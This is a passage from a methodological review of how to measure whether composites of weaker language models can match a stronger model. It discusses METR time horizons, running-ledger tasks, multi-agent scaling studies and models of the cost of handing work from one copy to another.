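The amount of text is another variable. In their survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can attend to and from what a system remembers between sessions. Long, rambling descriptions add text to a ledger without adding steps. An experimenter can test the effect of text alone by padding a 10-entry ledger with irrelevant text until it is as long as a 250-entry one. If accuracy per entry falls as much as it does on the 250-entry ledger, the drop comes from the added text rather than the added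 steps.

### METR's time horizon

For natural tasks, which have no common step to count, the best-known measure of length is human working time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

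METR then fits its S-shaped curve to the agents' results on the same tasks. In one common form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. METR chooses h and b separately for each model, so as to make the observed results as likely as possible. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its 59-minute horizon, b is close to 1. The curve then gives about 33% success at two hours and 20% at four. (Ord's half-life would give 6% at four hours.)

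METR measures an agent's horizon by how long tasks take people who are new to them. An experienced employee who already knew the program would often finish a one-hour task sooner. Agents are also usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for an hour.

Choices about human timing have large effects on the models' measured horizons. METR ignores attempts in which the person failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) counted those attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons grow from model to model changed by less than 10% in every variation.

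Comparing a composite with a strong reference has the same advantage. If every human time is twice what it should be, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. This works only if both systems attempt the same tasks, so a composite's horizon on one suite is not comparable with a strong model's published horizon on another. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January 2026, the measured horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the change of tasks and random variation between runs.

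The tasks should also come from one field, because time horizons differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) extended the method from software and research to areas such as self-driving and computer use. According to METR's January note on limitations, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. Other substitutes for length may not predict success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success.

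Even within one field, multiplying human time by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A composite that scores as well on 30-minute tasks as on 3-minute ones has given only weak evidence that it can handle longer tasks.

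### Why the suite runs out at 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the 50% point of a curve requires tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model usually fails. METR's January suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and the newest models could already do most of the suite. When five tasks determine the end of a curve, one extra success changes the success rate there by 20 percentage points.

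The lengths of the longest tasks are also doubtful. METR disclosed that people had completed only five of those 31 under measured conditions and that the times for the other 26 were estimates. Tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to include some whose times are too high. If a model solves a six-hour task that METR has recorded as 20 hours, its horizon rises more than it should. Using one approach, METR estimated that correcting for such noise could reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

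Adding long tasks makes the horizon estimate more precise. When METR raised their number from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. *How to game the METR plot* bluntly criticizes the reliance on so few tasks, claiming that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". It also suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond ordinary benchmark accuracy. A researcher can address that objection by publishing the success rate at each task length alongside the horizon.

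METR revised its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks with much longer estimated times and more open-ended goals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the earlier suite. The new tasks also require more judgement, so a drop in success on them may have little to do with length.

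### Choosing the lengths and scoring the runs

Task lengths should grow by a constant factor, which is four in the table. The table applies the p^L formula to the invented ledger, with step accuracies of 0.99 for a component alone, 0.997 for the composite and 0.998 for the strong reference.

| Entries | Component alone | Composite | Strong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 16 | 85% | 95% | 97% |
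| 64 | 53% | 83% | 88% |
| 256 | 8% | 46% | 60% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 5% | 13% |

At lengths of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, the component alone would score 13%, 2% and then almost nothing, so the researcher would learn little about where it starts to fail. The table has the same number of lengths but covers the component's whole decline.

The longest tasks must be long enough that the strong reference usually fails them too. At 16 entries the composite succeeds 95% of the time and the reference 97%, so someone who stopped there might conclude that the composite had matched the stronger model. At 256 entries the gap is 14 points. A reasonable upper limit is about three times the reference's 50% horizon, where the reference would succeed in one run in eight if its error rate were constant. The reference in the table has a horizon of 346 entries, so the limit is about 1,040.

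This rule requires very long runs when the reference is very reliable. If GPT-5's error rate in the 2025 running-sum test was constant, its 50% horizon was about 6,800 additions and the limit would have been around 20,000. Experimenters can shorten the runs by making each step harder, provided that they give every system the harder steps and measure step accuracy again. Using a script to generate new ledgers for every run ensures that no model has seen the answers in training.

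Natural tasks might take people 30 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours or 32 hours. Few should be shorter than half an hour, because Fithian found little change in difficulty below that length. Each length should have a similar mix of work, so if a third of the two-hour tasks are debugging, about a third of the eight-hour tasks should be too. People should complete as many of the long tasks as the budget allows, because time estimates are least reliable for those tasks.

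The examiner should then score every step as well as the final result. At the greatest lengths, nearly every run fails, and thirty failures in thirty runs are consistent with any true success rate up to about 10%. The same thirty runs at 1,024 entries contain more than 30,000 steps, and scoring them shows how often errors occur and whether they become more frequent. Chen and colleagues found that researchers across the field were adopting step-by-step measures for this reason.

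Because one early mistake makes every later total wrong, the examiner should mark each step twice, once for the new total and once for the change from the previous total. Sinha and colleagues score the change, whether or not the previous total was right. To estimate the step accuracy the formula requires, the examiner should count only steps that start from a correct total and record the others separately to see whether old mistakes cause new ones.

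Format failures need to be counted separately. In the running-sum tests, Qwen3 8B often lost marks because it wrote its working in the space reserved for the answer. When Gemma3 12B had to do ten additions per turn, it eventually ran out of room for text and stopped giving valid answers. On a graph of success against length, that would look like a collapse, even though the model might have continued accurately with a shorter record.

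One long run by a single model can also provide results for every shorter length, because the first 64 entries of a longer ledger are themselves a 64-entry ledger. The results at different lengths are then not independent, since one bad run lowers every later point on the curve. A composite needs separate runs at each length if its scaffold divides a 1,024-entry ledger differently from a 64-entry one.

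Natural tasks rarely have steps that a script can grade, but the examiner can write down milestones before the runs begin, such as reproducing a bug, finding its cause and passing a set of tests. A system may skip some milestones and still reach the goal, or reach them all and deliver a program that doesn't work. The final result should therefore decide whether a run succeeded, and the milestones should be used to locate the failures.

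## Varying the strength of the components

In published experiments, swapping better models into a scaffold has improved the composite steadily, improved it only once the components reached a minimum competence, or hardly changed it. The experiments measured component strength in different ways, and their scaffolds left very different amounts of work to the models.

### Four ways to vary strength

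Using several sizes of one model family keeps the developer and most of the training the same. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on turning written requests into edits of a 3D scene. Bigger models weren't reliably better. At identifying which objects a request referred to, they scored 5%, 55%, 36%, 41% and 45%, from smallest to largest. Each score comes from only 22 requests, so chance could explain the order of the larger four. The smallest model failed in a different way, producing no readable command in 51 of its 88 attempts across all subtasks. Such format failures need to be counted separately, as in the running-sum tests.

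A general capability index puts models from different developers on one scale. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages tests in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. The index is a rough guide to how well a model works as an agent, and its correlation with the models' average success on the study's tasks was only 0.45. It ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 (55) below GPT-5 nano (59), the smallest version of GPT-5, partly because Sonnet scored 37% on a mathematics competition and nano scored 79%. Artificial Analysis had not rated every model, so Kim and colleagues reconstructed some of the values. For the three weakest models, between four and six of the eight test scores are estimates. The scale is therefore least certain at the bottom, where a minimum competence would show up.

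Accuracy on the subtasks is p in the earlier formula, so it is the best measure for predicting a composite. But the subtasks change whenever someone redesigns the scaffold, and using this measure can make a prediction circular. When Kim and colleagues replaced the index with each model's average success as a single agent on their benchmarks, their statistical model fitted better, but a fifth of the results to be predicted were those same single-agent scores. Measuring subtask accuracy on separate examples avoids this circularity.

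The researcher can also vary how long one model thinks before answering. This keeps the model's knowledge constant, but it changes the cost, and more thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) treat a step's failure probability as a function of both the thinking budget and the amount of text in front of the model. They assume that more thinking never raises the failure rate and that more text never lowers it. In their imagined ledger, a fresh copy of a model fails on about 1% of entries, while a copy that has worked through the ledger alone fails on 5% by entry 22 and 19% by entry 100. A single strength score would hide that difference. If a team shares a fixed thinking budget, each added member leaves less for the others, so a test that seems to vary only the number of components also weakens them.

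The scaffold may suit some models better than others. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and acknowledged that tuned prompts might have produced different curves. A fixed scaffold isolates the effect of the components, while a tuned one is closer to what a determined user would build. A researcher could sensibly run several sizes of one model family in a fixed scaffold and plot the results against measured subtask accuracy. Retuning for the weakest and strongest sizes would then show whether the curve depends on the scaffold.

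### Nine models, five arrangements, six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, published their study in December 2025 and later revised it. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with index values from 42 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 71 (GPT-5). Each model worked in five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- an "independent" team of three copies that never communicate, whose outputs a final stage joins together;
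- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator gives work to three copies and combines the results;
- a decentralised team, in which three copies debate until they agree;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between the workers.

Nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks make 180 configurations. The last two benchmarks used only eight models, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet by then, and added 80 configurations, for a total of 260. The table gives success rates averaged across the models.

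| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |

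The study's headline range, from +80.8% to −70%, is relative to the single agent's score. In percentage points, the centralised team scored 28 higher than the single agent on financial analysis, and the independent team scored 40 lower on crafting. The financial questions are easy to divide, since one copy can read company filings while another reads the news. In crafting, each action depends on the result of the last. A single agent might look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, whereas a centralised team assigned one copy to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every copy could already see.

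Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of component strength with the other factors held constant. Success rose linearly with the index, and an increase of one standard deviation, or roughly ten index points, was associated with a rise of about 13 percentage points in success (95% interval 3 to 22). The line would have curved upwards if components needed a minimum competence, or downwards if success reached a plateau. The estimated curvature was zero, and the margin of error allows only a slight curve.

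This looks like the smooth rise from the grid, but the line is an average over six benchmarks and five arrangements, so an upward bend on one benchmark could cancel a downward bend on another. The evidence for the rise also weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity between results on the same benchmark. The p-value went from 0.008 to 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

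They then tested the equation on three later models, all with an index of 75, using the web research tasks. It predicted that each would score 52% as a single agent, but they scored 45%, 36% and 34%. Its predictions for teams were closer, with an average error of 6 points. Success may level off above an index of 71, or the index may not compare developers fairly, but three models on one benchmark are too little evidence to tell.

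The equation explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results (a cross-validated R² of 0.37). A much simpler version with only the index, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. By AIC, a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the full equation was the worst of the four versions Kim and colleagues compared. Each of the six benchmarks also had a different number of tools, so that variable works much like a label for the benchmark. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the model's strength and the kind of task.

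The study's regression has no term to measure whether stronger models gain more from being combined. In one comparison, on financial analysis, centralised teams of weaker Google models averaged 74%, while single OpenAI models, whose average index was nine points higher, scored 46.5%. The teams' figure is doubtful because the averages given for the three developers imply an overall mean of 72%, but the study elsewhere reports 63%.

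### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Above that level, they argued, the remaining room for improvement is too small to make up for the coordination overhead. On software repair and command-line tasks, the rule held for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

The threshold is less reliable as a general law. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, which is above the threshold, yet the decentralised team did slightly better. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored well below the threshold, yet the centralised team did worse. Kim and colleagues calculated the threshold by dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the numerator, the effect of adding agents when the single agent's score is average, was not distinguishable from zero. The p-value for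 the term behind the claimed saturation rose from 0.004 to 0.105 when they allowed for similarity between results from the same benchmark. They still call saturation their most robust finding because the separate term for single-agent success survived this correction, but that term shows only that teams tend to do better where a single agent does better.

Three other limits affect how much weight the study can bear:

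- On software repair and command-line jobs, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so a typical score could be off by 20 points in either direction.
- The independent team took no vote. The final stage joined the three outputs without comparing them, so its poor results are not evidence against voting.
- The budgets may not have matched. Kim and colleagues report equal budgets, but their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 between them.

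The independent team also had an "error amplification" of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for the centralised team. This is an estimate, from records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the regression, neither the amplification term nor its interaction with the number of tools was significant, but its interaction with single-agent success was.

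### Teams of mixed strength

Most of these teams contained copies of one model, but in a smaller experiment on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models. Teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers scored slightly lower than teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers in all three model families (19% against 21% for OpenAI, 18% against 23% for Google and 37% against 42% for Anthropic). This suggests that the workers' strength matters more than the orchestrator's, but gaps of two to five points on about 100 tasks could easily be chance.

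Centralised mixed teams averaged 12.6 points below a team made entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised ones averaged 2 points above it. One GPT-5 debating with two copies of GPT-5 nano scored 51%, compared with 50% for three copies of GPT-5. Replacing two of the three strong models therefore didn't visibly lower the score, but the remaining one may have been mainly responsible for it, so a test of whether weak models suffice has to leave the strong model out.

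### A decomposition that helped only the stronger models

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported far less encouraging results for weak components in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. They audited six automated frameworks, programs that design a composite for each task or choose one from a menu. Their baseline was the most common of five answers from the same model.

This simple vote beat the frameworks in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was HLE-Maths, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Five of the six frameworks beat the vote there when GPT-5 was the component, the best by 38% to 34%, but none did with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

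No framework brought GPT-4o close to GPT-5 either. The table compares GPT-4o's best framework result on each benchmark with a single answer from GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Best GPT-4o composite | GPT-5, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 53% | 87% |
| HLE-Maths | 4% | 30% |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 19% | 44% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 65% | 83% |

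These gaps might reflect badly designed composites rather than weak components. Half of one framework's final designs only ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. *PACE* (2026), a re-analysis of nine studies, found that five of the frameworks beat a single answer in only 28% to 50% of comparisons. It also notes that one of the frameworks, MAS-Orchestra, shares authors with the audit, so the auditors had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

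To find out what a good design could do, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that suits a composite, then designed a composite for it by hand. Each of the task's 588 problems gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The question is which investor had the earliest or latest date on which a further trade would have reached a target profit or loss. In the composite, one component turns the question into a structured form, others find each investor's trades and prices, and others calculate the profit and the price needed. Ordinary Python code passes work between the components, runs the investors' calculations in parallel and makes the final comparison.

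| Component | One answer | Vote of five | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.9% | 26.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 48.5% | 57.0% | 96.5% |

The same decomposition did almost nothing for GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and calculation errors that the design couldn't repair. It helped GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI's open-weight model) somewhat and nearly solved the task with GPT-5. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that there is a "competency floor" below which a composite can't benefit from its structure.

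The GPT-5 result contradicts the 45% threshold as a general rule. One copy of GPT-5 already scored above 45%, and a good decomposition of the task doubled that score. The threshold may apply to generic teams, whose members divide up a task without a plan designed for it.

The results also count against the idea that weaker models can replace a stronger one. GPT-OSS-120B in the expert design scored 36%, below a single answer from GPT-5. A better scaffold can also widen the gap between models. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was 35 points with voting and 74 points with the expert design.

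The evidence for a minimum competence is weaker than it looks in the table. Choosing an investor at random would be right about 25% of the time, according to the dataset's statistics. GPT-4o's scores are all slightly below that, so the expert design may have improved many of its intermediate steps without any effect on the final score. Three models are also too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep but smooth rise, and nothing in the data lies between 36% and 96%. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B also generate long reasoning before answering and GPT-4o does not, so the minimum might depend on this reasoning as much as on general strength.

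### Two nearly flat lines

Two papers from October 2026 report that component strength hardly matters once the task is well decomposed. Gowda's scene-editing experiment tested nine models, ranging from the half-billion-parameter Qwen model to Claude Fable 5.1. When the models had to write each editing command themselves, they scored between 27% and 89% overall. Gowda then moved most of that work into ordinary code, which looked up the objects by name, chose the operation and left the model to fill in the remaining values. With this change, the models scored between 85% and 90%.

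The line is flat because the code assigned both the object and the operation in 31 of every 32 commands. All nine models therefore had the same score, 86%, for choosing the operation. Assigning the operation raised the scores of the weak models but lowered those of six stronger ones, which had scored at least 95% when they chose for themselves.

The models still handled one subtask, naming unlabelled objects. Scores ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the two strongest, a difference of three objects out of nine. The code could look objects up only because a person had already named them. Gowda measured the effect in one kind of task, using software Gowda had built, and points out that writing the code and the names takes real effort.

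Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, left more of the work to the models. Their system checks whether a conversation, or a record of an AI agent's actions, complies with a written policy. It turns the policy into a program of narrow, usually yes-or-no questions, which a cheap model answers without extended thinking. Code selects the text for each question, does any counting and combines the answers into a verdict. Mazza and Levi call the cheap model the executor, and report that accuracy becomes "largely insensitive to the choice of executor".

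The flatness here comes from how the program is built. Strong models draft it, the cheap model that will run it tries it out, and the strong models reword or split the questions it gets wrong. Weaker executors end up with longer programs. By the end, the questions are so easy that a better model has little room to improve on the results. This is good evidence that weak models can carry out a plan that a strong model has fitted to them, but much weaker evidence that they could have managed without the strong model. Making the comparison fair includes deciding whether to count that help. All four tasks also end in a verdict or a set of labels, and none requires the system to produce a long piece of work.

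### When each pattern should appear

The formula for dependent steps accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose a job has 12 steps that must all be right, and code can do some of them without error. The table shows how often the composite succeeds, depending on how many steps the models still do.

| Model's step accuracy | Models do 12 steps | Models do 3 steps | Models do 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
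| 0.70 | 1% | 34% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 28% | 73% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 86% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 97% | 99% |

When the models do all 12 steps, the success rate stays near zero until they are quite accurate, then climbs quickly. On a graph, it looks as if the models need a minimum level of competence, although the arithmetic contains no threshold. The share-trading task may work this way. If it takes about three model steps for each of four investors, GPT-5's score of 96.5% corresponds to a step accuracy of about 0.997, and GPT-OSS-120B's 36.1% to about 0.92, or less if some of its answers were lucky guesses. A gap of about eight points per step would then be enough to produce a 60-point gap on the whole task.

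If this is the explanation, the minimum competence rises with task length. To succeed half the time without correcting errors, a composite needs components with a step accuracy of 0.944 over 12 steps, 0.993 over 100 and 0.997 over 250. A claim about minimum competence should therefore state the task length.

There may also be a real threshold, where the weak model can't do one of the steps at all. Testing the model on each subtask separately helps show whether there is one. If GPT-4o found the right prices 90% of the time and calculated correctly 90% of the time, better checking might be enough to fix the composite. If it almost never calculated the required price correctly, the composite would need a calculator or a better model.

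Success is likely to rise in a straight line with component strength when the results are averaged over many tasks of different difficulty. Success on each task may rise steeply, but the steep rises occur at different levels of strength, so the average smooths them out. Kim and colleagues' line fits this description. It may predict average success over a mixed workload well but be a poor guide to whether a particular long task can be completed.

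A flat line means that either the models do very little or even the weakest model tested is nearly perfect at the work left to it. A researcher can check the first possibility by running the scaffold with a component that answers at random. In Gowda's system, such a component would presumably still score about 86% at choosing operations. To check the second, the researcher can use weaker models or longer tasks until some of the composites fail.

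The formula also helps in choosing components. To see a whole curve, the researcher needs composites whose predicted success runs from about 10% to 90%. If nothing corrects errors, this requires step accuracies from 0.79 to 0.99 for a 10-entry ledger, but from 0.991 to 0.9996 for a 250-entry one. Only one or two of the models that span the first range may fall in the second, so each task length may need its own set of models.

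## Splitting the task and passing on the work

Suppose a model has reached entry 125 of a 250-entry ledger. It can carry on, with the bank lines and working for those 125 entries still in its *context*, the text it reads when it answers. Or it can write a short note and let a fresh copy take over. The fresh copy has much less to read, so it is less likely to lose its place, but the note is all it has from the earlier work. Splitting the task helps only if the shorter context prevents more errors than the information lost in the handoffs causes.

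### Why one agent ought to be enough

Two papers from 2026 give mathematical reasons to expect that splitting never helps. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for the full context of a single agent, and M for the messages that the members of a team pass on. The messages are made from the context, so a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

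I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C carries about Y. Summarising a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The same is true of error rates. Suppose a team works from the messages and is wrong 10% of the time. A single agent with the full context could write the same messages to itself, apply the team's rule to them, and also be wrong 10% of the time. So the best possible agent with the full context does at least as well as the best possible team.

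Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved a broader version for any network of components that pass messages forward without loops. If no new information enters, no such network can beat a single ideal decision maker who has the same information. They also calculated the loss from relying on the final messages instead of the full information. Under the Brier score, which penalises a probability by its squared error, this loss is the average squared difference between the probabilities justified by the full information and those justified by the final messages.

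By this account, a planner, a critic and a reviewer that all read the same documents add no new information. A component that queries the bank's database does add information, but a single agent given the same query result would again do at least as well.

Both theorems concern the best possible use of the information. Tran and Kiela call this assumption "perfect context utilization", and real models fall short of it because they overlook and confuse things in long texts. A model that uses C poorly in effect sees a degraded copy of it, and M can be more useful than that copy without violating the inequality. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up as the context gets worse. Anchan and Sen note that teams did outperform the single model when Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the context by masking or replacing parts of it.

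Tran and Kiela compared single agents with chains of workers, all given undamaged context, on questions that require linking several facts. They used four models and equal budgets of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and chains 37.6%. (With 100 tokens, chains led by 36.4% to 29.0%, but the models barely reasoned on so small a budget.) Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one of the two question sets, scoring 60% alone and 66% as a chain. They also found that Gemini tends to stop thinking well short of its budget in a single call, so several calls may simply have produced more thinking.

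These questions are short, so a single agent has little context to handle. That may also explain why Kim and colleagues' teams did worse than a single agent at Minecraft crafting, which a single agent could finish in a few turns. We can infer little from either result about a 250-entry ledger.

### Putting a price on context and handoffs

Anchan and Sen measure both effects in the same unit, so researchers can subtract one from the other. If a step fails with probability ε, its *log-loss* is g = −ln(1 − ε). Adding log-losses is the same as multiplying success probabilities, so a task with a total log-loss of G succeeds with probability e^(−G). For small failure rates, g nearly equals ε. A step that fails 1% of the time has a log-loss of about 0.01, and a task with a total log-loss of 0.69 succeeds half the time.

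In the p^L formula, every step has the same log-loss. In this model, a step's log-loss rises with the length of the context. The task description in Anchan and Sen's imagined ledger takes up 1,000 tokens, and each entry adds 400. Log-loss starts at 0.002 and rises by 0.000005 per token. A component working alone therefore has a log-loss of 0.007 + 0.002t at entry t, which is 0.009 at the first entry and 0.207 at the hundredth.

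Each handoff adds a fixed risk of 0.02, as if one handoff in fifty ruined the ledger. The note is 300 tokens long, and reading it slightly raises the risk for each entry that follows. A fresh component's first entry has a risk of 0.0105, so the handoff and that entry together add 0.0305.

For the lone component, each entry from the twelfth onwards costs more than that. But a composite that hands off after every entry has by then paid for ten handoffs that cost more than they saved, and it takes until entry 22 to make up the loss. In general, splitting after every entry wins when the number of entries exceeds

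2(h + λs) / (λk),

where h is the cost of a handoff, λ the rise in log-loss per token, s the length of the note and k the number of tokens per entry. For the imagined ledger this comes to 21.5, so one component should do ledgers of up to 21 entries alone.

Handing off after every entry is wasteful, though. In a batch of m entries, the growing context costs about λkm/2 per entry on average, and the handoff costs h/m per entry. The sum is smallest when

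m = √(2h / (λk)),

which is 4.47 here, so on long ledgers each component should take four or five entries. A handoff that cost four times as much would only double the best batch size. The table applies the model to four arrangements.

| Entries | One component | Handoff after every entry | After every 5 | After every 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% | 84% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% | 67% |
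| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% | 35% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% | 16% | 12% |

With batches of five, splitting starts to help at 8 entries instead of 22, so anyone who reports this threshold should also report the batch size.

Neither formula includes the starting log-loss of 0.002, so a weaker component whose accuracy declines with context at the same rate should get batches of the same size, although it will succeed less often. Splitting can't fix a component that already fails often on short texts, which may be why the expert design didn't help GPT-4o on the share-trading task.

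When context has no effect on accuracy, λ is zero and every handoff does harm with no benefit, so the model is consistent with the two theorems. The effect of context may also level off at some length. Splitting then helps if the total benefit over a batch exceeds the harm from a handoff, even when the benefit on a single step does not. In one of Anchan and Sen's numerical checks, handing off after every step never helped at any length they tried, but handing off after every two steps helped on every task of 28 steps or more.

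In this model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own note gains and loses exactly as much as one that hands the work to a second component. A test of combination should include that single agent as a baseline. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to teamwork a benefit that comes from deleting old text.

Anchan and Sen compare a composite only with a single copy of the same model, but the same arithmetic also applies to a strong reference. Suppose the reference has a tenth of the component's log-loss at every context length. At 50 entries, it succeeds 75% of the time, against 41% for the composite with batches of five. At 100 entries, the rates are 34% and 16%. The composite overtakes the reference at about 180 entries, when both succeed less than 4% of the time. The reference could also clear its own context, and it would then keep its lead.

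### One hundred ledgers at three lengths

Anchan and Sen then tested whether measurements of the two costs could predict how well a composite does. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, at its low reasoning setting.

Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000 and contains deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds, releases and reversals. A hold sets an amount aside, and a release returns it 3 to 12 entries later. The release gives only the hold's identification number, not the amount, and reversals refer back in the same way, so a component has to find the amount in its context or in the note. Filler text brings each entry to about 400 tokens.

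They first measured how context length affects accuracy, using 17,000 steps taken by single agents. The failure rate was 2.7% when the context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000. The rate rises much more steeply than in the imagined ledger, where it would be about 17% at 36,000 tokens.

To measure how much is lost in a handoff, Anchan and Sen had the model do 12 entries on each of 100 separate ledgers, then do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The failure rate per step was 2.0% with the medium-length note, which averaged 183 tokens, and 5.2% in the same conversation. The rate was lower with the note only because the note is so much shorter than the full history. After correcting for the difference in length, they estimated the loss from a handoff at 0.036. The loss was 0.077 for notes averaging 137 tokens and 0.015 for notes averaging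 255 tokens, so a slightly longer note seemed to lose much less.

These measurements put the crossover at 10 entries when each component of the composite does five. Anchan and Sen then ran both systems on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. They left fees out of the main score because a fee depends on the current balance, so it is wrong whenever the balance is wrong. A run succeeded if all entries except fees were right and every note passed on the balance unchanged.

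| Entries | One component, predicted / observed | Composite, predicted / observed | Final balance right, one component / composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

The composite outperformed the lone component at all three lengths, and every observed rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. The lone component did slightly better than predicted at 20 and 50 entries, as one would expect if its failures cluster on hard ledgers. At 100 entries, the composite processed about 200,000 input tokens per ledger, while the lone component processed about 2 million because it reread its whole history at every step.

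The success of the prediction is weaker evidence than it seems. An error of nine points is large when the success rates themselves are 7% and 11%. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, so the composite's results could have influenced how they did the calculation, even though those results were not an input to it. The loss from each handoff is also very uncertain. The estimate is 0.036, but the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, which includes zero. A ledger of 100 entries needs 19 handoffs, so if the loss from each were 0.18, the predicted success rate would be about a fifteenth as high. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 either side would take roughly 50 times as many ledgers, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

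The predicted crossover, at 10 entries with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, remains untested because the shortest ledgers had 20 entries. Testing it would take runs at 5, 10 and 15 entries, with many more than 100 ledgers at each length because the two systems should perform similarly there. Anchan and Sen also tried only one batch size in the composite. It was close to the 4.8 that their formula gives for this model, but nobody has checked whether batches of two or ten do worse.

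The experiment also did not vary component strength. The model predicts that components whose accuracy holds up better in long contexts should work alone for longer. If so, a scaffold built for today's models may split the work too finely for next year's, and a test that keeps the scaffold fixed while swapping in better components will underestimate the best composite of the strongest components. The experiment included no stronger model for comparison, so it shows that splitting the work helped one weak model, but not whether the result came close to a stronger model's performance.

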